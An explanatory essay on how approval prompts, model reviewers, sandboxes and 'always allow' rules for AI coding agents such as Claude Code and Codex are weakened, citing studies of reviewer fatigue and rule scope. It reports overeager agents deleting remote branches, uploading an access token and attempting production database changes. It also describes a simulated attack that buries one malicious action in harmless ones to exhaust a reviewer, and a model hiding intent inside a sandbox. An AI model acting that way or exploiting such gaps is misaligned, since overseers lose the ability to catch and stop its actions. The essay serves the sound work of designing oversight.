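# How oversight checks for AI agents are weakened to save time and cost

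## What does an oversight check do, and what does it cost?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test, for example, will open files, run the test, edit the code, run the test again and perhaps send the result to a shared repository. Each action beyond producing text, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the process as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model plans, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back.

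The harness can also contain oversight checks. An oversight check is a point at which a person or a separate system can see an agent's action and stop, change or report it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the developers' own experience that show why checks are needed. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeager agents, which took more initiative than the user intended.

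Most of the public detail about such checks concerns two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### One step of an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the model decides to delete an old branch. It writes a proposed tool call containing the exact command. At this stage the call is only text.

The harness then compares the call with stored rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, refuse it, or require the harness to ask the user. Anthropic documents that the product's auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, and the first step that matches decides the outcome. A matching rule normally decides immediately. If no rule matches, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, except in a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to a reviewer.

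The reviewer may be a person, who sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse a single action before it runs. It may also be a model reviewer, a separate AI model that decides in the person's place. Claude Code offers both, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions with the model reviewer on. When the model reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to showing the person approval prompts.

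An approved action runs, often inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and with a sandbox that the operating system enforces, typically around the current project folder. The sandbox sets the technical limits of what the agent can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask, for instance because an action would cross those limits (OpenAI, 2026).

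Last comes a log entry. The result of the action goes back to the model, and the loop starts again.

### A month of tool calls

Suppose a coding agent makes 5,000 tool calls in a month, of which 4,500 stay inside its sandbox and 500 leave it. Ten of those 500 are harmful, for example because they delete something nobody wanted deleted or send a file to the wrong place.

Real traffic can look roughly like the invented agent's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to a model reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The invented agent leaves its sandbox somewhat more often (10% of calls against 7.2%). The snapshot has no count of harmful actions to compare with the invented agent's ten, because the reviewer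 may have refused some harmless actions and approved some harmful ones.

Harmful actions are so rare in the example that a bad reviewer is hard to spot from accuracy alone. Someone who approves all 500 actions without reading them is right 98% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. A check is better measured by its recall, which is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it wrongly stops. A reviewer who stops 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 5 of the 490 harmless ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 1%.

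### Five properties of a useful check

Coverage is the share of actions that reach a check. In the example, 500 of the 5,000 calls reach a check at the sandbox boundary, so its coverage is 10%. That is enough only because all ten harmful calls cross the boundary, and no one can assume that in a real deployment. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the model reviewer in Codex, lists as a limit that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it. A coverage percentage is therefore of little use without knowing which actions the check misses.

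Binding is how exactly an approval fits the action, target, agent and time for which the reviewer gave it. It is often looser than it looks, because prompts show a command and leave out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. A person who sees only the command approves it without seeing what that code does. Claude Code's auto mode binds some approvals more tightly. According to Anthropic, telling the agent that it can force-push, meaning overwrite the shared history of a project, is not enough to permit it. The user has to name the specific branch, and the permission then covers one such action unless the user says that it should stand.

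Freshness means that the facts behind an approval still hold when the agent acts. Suppose a developer reads every line of setup.py and approves the command to run it, and the agent then edits the script and runs it again. The same command now runs code the developer hasn't reviewed. Or suppose the developer approves the deletion of a branch that holds nothing of value, and a colleague adds a week's work to it before the agent deletes it. The approval was bound to that exact branch, but the facts behind it had changed. People in computer security have long been suspicious of remembered permissions for this reason.

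Checks also differ in timing. A blocking check must finish before the action can run. An after-the-fact check runs during or after the action, and can only interrupt, undo or report. In one Claude Code mode, for example, the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. This is reasonable for text under version control, which keeps the old copies, but it works poorly for emails, which generally can't be unsent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that agents could offer checkpoints and rollback, so that developers can undo unwanted effects without having to catch every problem in advance. It also advises teams to treat code review and action approval as separate checks. This makes sense because finished code may look fine and show no trace of a database that the agent altered while writing it.

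The fifth property is attention, which is whether the reviewer really examines the action. Without it, a check that has the other four properties is useless. Attention is also the hardest property to observe from outside, though Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one direct test, in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. For a model reviewer, the practical measure is recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches.

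### Three costs

Every blocking check makes the agent wait. A model reviewer adds one more round trip to a server before the action runs. When a person has to approve the action, the agent waits until that person comes back, which may be the next morning if the agent is working overnight. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page, and that Codex's restrictions often made long background sessions impossible.

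Checks by a model also use computing power. Each one in Claude Code sends part of the session's history and the pending action to the reviewer, and on some business accounts those tokens (the units of text by which model use is billed) count towards the customer's usage. To reduce this overhead, file reads and edits in the working folder skip the reviewer, so most of the overhead comes from shell commands and network operations. Anthropic also split auto mode's review into two stages. A quick first pass gives a one-word verdict, and slower reasoning runs only on what the first pass flags. OpenAI's reviewer also saves computing by running a model at a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues, who describe it, found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

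Human attention is the third cost and probably the largest. If a person spends thirty seconds on each of the 500 boundary crossings in the example, reviewing them takes a little over four hours a month and causes more than twenty interruptions each working day. A developer with ten such agents would spend a full working week of every month on prompts. Such loads are plausible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes hundreds of prompts in a single session, and Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. Accounts of what agents save seldom include this effort, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* argues that productivity studies should count supervision as well as output.

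An oversight check can use more computing to interrupt people less. In OpenAI's snapshot, a person approving by hand would have been interrupted 720 times. The model reviewer used computing to make all 720 decisions instead, and the agent stopped to ask the user three times.

Refusing to cut back on checks also carries risks. Trębacz and colleagues saw frustrated Codex users switch off the sandbox and approvals, or grant permissions so broad that little was left to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from the companies' submissions that approval of each action is "already showing strain", and cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The strictest written policy may therefore not be the safest in practice, and a shortcut should be compared with what people would do without it.

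### What each shortcut spends

Products and organisations have found six main ways to cut these costs. The simplest is the cached approval, where the harness stores an earlier approval and reuses it for later actions without a new decision. A cached approval that covers a whole class of actions until someone removes it, such as "always allow", is a standing permission. Session trust covers everything in one working session, or carries over into a resumed one. Codex offers a narrower version, where users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

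| Shortcut | How it saves time or cost | What it spends |
|---|---|---|
| Cached approval | An old yes covers new actions | Binding, freshness |
| Session trust | Permission stays open as the work moves on | Freshness |
| Batched review | One decision covers many actions | Attention |
| Late checks | The action does not wait for the verdict | Timing |
| Sampling | The reviewer inspects only some actions | Coverage |
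| Cheaper reviewers | A smaller or faster model decides | Recall |

The losses multiply when shortcuts combine. Suppose that standing permissions let 300 of the example's 500 outside calls run without review, and that a model reviewer with 80% recall examines the other 200. If the harmful calls are spread evenly, four of the ten reach the reviewer, which catches about three. The reviewer's maker can truthfully advertise 80% recall, but the user's system catches only 32% of harmful calls, because just 40% of outside calls are reviewed (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). Therate may well be lower in practice, since a permission for every command that begins with "python" covers nearly anything a program can do. OpenAI's documentation warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its reviewer is meant to guard.

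### What a log of approvals leaves out

That month's log may show nothing wrong. In the monitoring data that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, every record of a completed tool call has the decision "accept", because a call that nobody accepted never ran, so if all 5,000 calls ran, the log shows 5,000 acceptances.

A second, more informative field gives the source of each decision. The value "config" means that the software decided without prompting anyone, based on a rule in the settings, the current permission mode, a permission left over from earlier in the session, or the tool being safe by nature. The field doesn't show which of these applied, so a deliberate company policy looks the same as a hasty click from an hour earlier. In interactive use, a person's new answer and later reuse of it have different labels. But in sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit or without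 a user present, a user's choice of "don't ask again" and every later call that matches it are all labelled "user_permanent", so a single click can look like many separate human decisions.

Even when a person clicks to approve an action, the click is little evidence of how carefully they reviewed it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and so is weak evidence of growing trust. Claude Code has a tracing feature, off by default, that can separately record how long each call waited for a permission decision. A one-second wait on a long command suggests that the person didn't read it properly, but a ten-minute wait could mean either that they read it carefully or that they were away from the screen.

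Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for when agents act faster than their reviewers can follow. They point out that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. They suggest tracking measures such as how long reviewers spend on each decision and how they perform on seeded tests, in which someone puts a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the queue to see whether the reviewer stops it.

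## What happens to attention when every action needs approval?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

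Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The model reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. The testers and the model both caught 137 commands and both missed 110, and the testers refused only 6 that the model allowed. Adding the testers' judgement to the model's would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, which is little extra protection.

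The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the model reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue surely explains some of the drop, but the late group may also have contained more of the careless testers to begin with, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was random.

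The destructive commands also threatened nothing that the testers cared about, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer with a live database might read more carefully, though knowing about the evaluation probably made the testers more careful too. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment measures recall but not the false-positive rate. Anthropic also makes the product, and it published the result in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. These problems can't easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but the exact figure of 13.6% is much less certain to hold for developers doing their own work.

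### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. A high approval rate alone can't establish that users are clicking by reflex. In the invented month of tool calls, 490 of the 500 actions that reached a reviewer were harmless, so a perfect reviewer would have approved 98% of them, more than real users approve.

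A little algebra makes the problem plain. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the reviewer has recall R and false-positive rate f, then

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − R).

If h is 2%, a reviewer who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none. Refusing two more harmless requests in every hundred lowers the rate by about as much. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate could therefore be paying close attention or almost none. The planted command avoids this problem because the experimenters know the right answer to that one prompt.

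Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, when the user is already thinking about what they want, whereas a prompt about a shell command usually interrupts something else. Still, users often reject a plan just to improve it. They may dislike a design choice or remember another requirement, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command does. The 39% is good evidence that users engage with plans, but finding out whether they would also notice a dangerous step would take an experiment that plants one.

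### Experiments in which danger is common

People do considerably better in short experiments with plenty of dangerous requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve approval requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests were hard to recognise. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the agent's earlier steps reveal the problem.

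Each volunteer saw one of four displays. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. The figure fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with the fourth display, which arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action. That last improvement is uncertain because, after statistical adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better than the third display to 3.8 points worse. Most of the total reduction in unsafe approvals came from adding the information rather than rearranging it.

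The information slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33.2 with the best display. At 500 prompts a month, that would add more than two hours. Volunteers with the best display also refused more of the harmless requests (14.2% against 8.3%).

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Not all of these approvals were lapses. Thirty participants let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven participants let it post publicly that they were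 away.

A second group of 44 saw only ten prompts, because a model had already cleared eight actions that the task required. This group was no stricter than the first, and approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. The difference between ten prompts and eighteen may be too small to matter, but the result is some evidence that cutting the number of prompts doesn't automatically restore attention.

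| Experiment | Dangerous or overreaching requests | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The people, tasks and kinds of danger differ too much for the table to isolate one cause. However, the easiest danger to recognise had the lowest catch rate. Anthropic's testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, while volunteers with an equally bare prompt stopped nearly half of a set of dangerous commands that included well-hidden ones. Those volunteers knew that their job was to approve or deny requests, and they had a reason to deny half of them.

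### Why people stop looking

Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. People habituate to prompts, responding less as the same kind of prompt recurs without consequence. In some cases they hardly respond even at first. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) examined whether phone users paid attention to the list of permissions that Android displayed before installing an app. In a 2012 talk, Egelman, a member of the research team, reported that 17% of laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42% did not know that permissions existed.

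Browser warnings have a better record. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data from Firefox and Chrome to observe more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. These results suggest that asking people can work. But a browser warning appears when something is probably wrong, whereas an approval prompt may appear for any command outside the rules. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit how many warnings people see, as CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reported at the time.

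#### Rare targets

The most thoroughly studied mechanism comes from research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of work, in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The effect can be stronger at lower rates. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game whose players missed 8% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

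Training does little to stop people from missing rare cases. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. Specialists in the study missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where they were common.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates two possible explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous items from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before objecting. Suppose a person's suspicion averages 0 for harmless items and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Someone who objects whenever suspicion exceeds 1 will miss 16% of the dangerous items and wrongly object to 16% of the harmless ones. If that person starts to object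 only above 2, misses rise to 50% and wrong objections fall to about 2%, even though sensitivity hasn't changed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this second kind of change when targets become rare. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

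The criterion shifted further in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right than in studies that gave no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback hear repeatedly that "nothing there" was correct. Approval prompts may work in much the same way, although reading commands may not be just like searching pictures. If a developer approves a command and the agent carries on and passes the tests, the approval looks right, even if the command also sent a file to the wrong place without anyone noticing.

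Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets explained little or nothing more in most of the statistical comparisons. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded cautiously that rarity probably has some direct effect as well.

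The two accounts suggest different remedies. If reviewers are attentive but have grown reluctant to object, showing them dangerous-looking requests more often should help, and seeded tests could do this. If their attention has drifted, shorter sessions and breaks look more promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn, so there is no quick fix in either case.

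#### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approval prompt encourages this bias because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only has to agree. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) include this bias in a larger argument that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that good oversight depends on understanding the task and knowing what the agent has done so far, and people keep up both by doing the work themselves. When an agent does the work instead, people are left with mostly routine approvals, which they handle by quick rules of thumb. Over time their skill and their grasp of the situation decline, so they are unprepared to step in when a rare failure occurs. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same pattern in industrial automation in 1983 and called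 it an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may end up training agents to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns material for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better tools, though necessary, won't solve the problem because they can't cure the fatigue of a long session.

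The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within one session, which fits the part of the argument about fatigue. The claim about lost skill is about months or years, and Mitchell and colleagues support it mainly with research on other uses of AI, including essay writing, and with accounts from developers. It is plausible, but the approval experiments can't confirm it because none of them followed reviewers for that long. Hossain and colleagues found a large benefit from a better display, but they tested it over twelve decisions, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last through two hundred.

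### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve them by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

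One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar things. A third, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, didn't read.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it should catch a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of such commands. The respondents may be more careful with their own projects. But they must notice that a request is risky before they can look more closely at it, and someone who is skimming may not. The survey answers are also self-reports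 from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so respondents probably overstate how careful they are.

Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to make an informed choice. These reports don't show how often agents cause harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

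### A model of limited capacity

If every extra prompt wears the reviewer down, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the load, which is the number of reviews so far:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)).

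In this model, the reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 100% at 25 reviews, 50% at 50 (100 − 2 × 25) and 20% at 65. It stays at 20% after that because the model includes no rest.

Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with a real set of 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran immediately, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

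With a capacity of C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. A reviewer who must judge all 125 actions spends roughly the last 60 at the floor, while one who judges 80 spends only about 15 there. Some dangerous actions skip review, but the scores are good enough that the saved attention prevents more misses than skipping review causes. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through under full review and 22% at the best setting.

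These results all come from simulation. Turan says that they follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the shape of the curve is a guess which no one has fitted to real people. One person judged which actions counted as dangerous, and two thirds of them did, far more than in normal work. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. Multiplying every reliability in the model by 0.17, about what those testers managed early in a session, doesn't change the best setting. But rationing then helps little, because the reviewer catches only about 10% of the danger at that setting, compared with 7% under full review.

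In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker exploits the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sends 26%, the attack fails until the stream reaches about 100 actions, because the reviewer doesn't run out of capacity before then.

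Whether removing approval prompts helps depends on which prompts are removed. In the invented month, ten of 500 requests are harmful, and a reviewer with a recall of 13.6% stops 1.4 of them on average. Suppose a shortcut removes 250 prompts, and the lighter load raises recall to 17%. If all 250 were harmless, the reviewer now stops 1.7 harmful actions on average. If the shortcut removed prompts without regard to risk, the reviewer sees only five of the harmful requests and stops 0.9 on average.

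## What does an "always allow" rule permit later?

An "always allow" rule also removes prompts, but it chooses which ones to remove by the wording of a command, which is a rough guide to risk. Like a cache, the rule has a stored answer (always "yes"), a key that determines which later actions get that answer, and a lifetime. The "yes" is usually sensible for the action on the screen, but the key may also match actions the user never considered, and the rule may outlast the reasons for approving it.

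### Keys and lifetimes in two products

When Claude Code requests permission to run a project's tests, the user can choose "Yes" or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the second choice allows the test command with any options. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves this rule in a settings file and applies it to all future sessions in the same repository, the folder that holds a project and its history. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

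Codex matches the opening words of a command. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for this feature, gives the example of a rule for "gh pr view", a command that displays a proposed code change. The rule allows any further words after it. A saved Codex rule can apply more broadly than a Claude Code rule. When a user adds a command to the allow list in the terminal, Codex writes the rule to the user's own settings, so it carries over to other projects. After that single approval, matching commands run without review and outside the sandbox.

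A harmful command can be chained after a harmless one, so Claude Code and Codex both split simple chains and check each part. Claude Code also withholds the "don't ask again" option when the prompt can't show everything the option would allow. Codex lets rule writers list example commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and tests them when loading the rule.

Codex may also suggest the key, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces one such prompt. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file outside the project. Codex generated a script in several parts and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have let Codex later use that command on any file the user could change, without asking. To notice this, the user has to judge a whole class of future commands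 in the middle of other work, which is harder than judging the one command on the screen.

### From one script to any program

The broadest "always allow" rules in common use name an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs instructions from another file. Suppose an agent asks to run "python report.py". The developer opens the script, sees that it only adds up some figures, and approves. After the fifth such prompt that afternoon, the developer writes a rule that allows any command beginning with "python".

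The next morning the agent writes a new script, cleanup.py, and proposes "python cleanup.py". The harness compares the command with the stored rules, finds that it begins with "python", and runs it. The comparison doesn't cover the contents of cleanup.py. A Python program can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs. The developer's approval of some arithmetic therefore covers nearly anything the agent can write in Python, unless a sandbox blocks it.

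Adding exceptions fixes little of this. In Claude Code, a rule forbidding an action overrides one allowing it, so the developer could allow Python and forbid deletion. But the forbidding rule also matches only the text of a command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and isn't a security boundary around the program. For example, a rule against reading a file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it. The filesystem study found the same weakness in real incidents. Of its 290 reports, 52 involved a filter that checked a command's text and missed its effect. In 77, restrictions on the product's own file tools failed because they didn't apply to shell commands.

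A rule can also be too narrow to match actions the developer meant to allow. Anthropic describes a rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub, a site that hosts code. The rule stops matching if the agent puts an option before the address or uses https instead of http. The developer is then asked to approve a download they thought they had already allowed, and each such prompt gives them a little more reason to broaden the rule.

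### How many developers write broad rules

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a shell allow-rule by hand. 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules that allow whole interpreters, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes one that allows nearly anything (48 of the 49.5 percentage points). Otherwise, about 24% of all users have such a rule. Even the lower figure is high, and use of these rules was growing by roughly a percentage point a week.

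Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who once accepted a rule for running tests with people who work with every prompt off. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts bypassed, 25%, is more informative. Anthropic's documentation recommends that mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage. Some of those sessions presumably ran in one, but the published figures don't show how many.

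Trębacz and colleagues found much the same at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file contained a standing permission to start another Codex agent with its checks off. The annoyance of repeated prompts is a better explanation than ignorance, since people who work at an AI company presumably understand what Python can do. The filesystem study likewise concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow".

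Many of these rules have had less effect since August 2026. Auto mode, now the default on most of Anthropic's plans, ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the model reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but if a developer leaves auto mode to do that and has an old rule allowing Python, Python commands run without a prompt or model review.

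### Oversight lost or oversight moved

Full auto-approval, which lets an agent run without any manual approval, is the broadest standing permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced Claude Code users, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

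Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a law requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less positive about the same numbers, noting that even experienced users don't interrupt in more than 90% of turns.

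A low interruption rate proves as little as a high approval rate, because most turns may need no intervention. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the listed reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. The list isn't exhaustive, and some corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions look like attempts to get a better result. They are good evidence that someone was watching at the time, but only weak evidence that the person would have noticed a harmful command.

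The trends also have other possible explanations. Anthropic's charts plot auto-approval and interruption separately against experience, so they don't show that the people who turned off prompts are the ones who interrupt. Nobody in the sample had been a user for more than five months, so reaching 750 sessions meant averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that the product then asked about each action by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

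A separate sample in the study, from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, gives less support to the optimistic reading. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. As Anthropic says, approving each step is less practical in a long task, but long tasks are also harder to follow without close involvement.

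On balance, the evidence is consistent with at least some users changing how they oversee agents, from approving actions to watching and interrupting. It is still unknown whether watching and interrupting catches as much as approving, but it would not have to catch much to match the paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### A grant and a later call

The loss of binding has a more exact description. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft on coding agents, separates the grant, which is the permission as the user gave it, from the call, which is a later action that the harness runs because of it. Slightly simplified, they look like this:

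grant = (person, agent, session, tool, scope)

call = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The scope is the pattern in the rule, such as "npm run test *", and the arguments are the exact text of the later command. The user can't compare the two directly, because they approve the pattern before any particular command exists.

Let A be the set of calls that the grant covers. Let E(c, s) be everything that happens when call c runs on a computer in state s, and let P(c) be the effects that the text of the grant permits. If the harness runs c without asking again, the approval has failed to bind when

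c ∉ A, or E(c, s) ⊄ P(c).

Either the call falls outside the grant, or the grant covers the call but the call has effects beyond those named in the grant. The state s includes installed scripts and settings, so the same command can do different things on two computers, or on the same computer on different days.

Wang's everyday example is a commit, which saves a snapshot of a project's changes. Claude Code had standing permission to run exactly one command, git commit -m "wip" (short for "work in progress"). The project also had a hook, a small script that ran automatically before each commit and added every changed file to the snapshot. Wang describes this as a common convention. One changed file held scratch notes that the user hadn't chosen to include. The agent had an ordinary task and nobody was attacking it, but the notes went into the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%).

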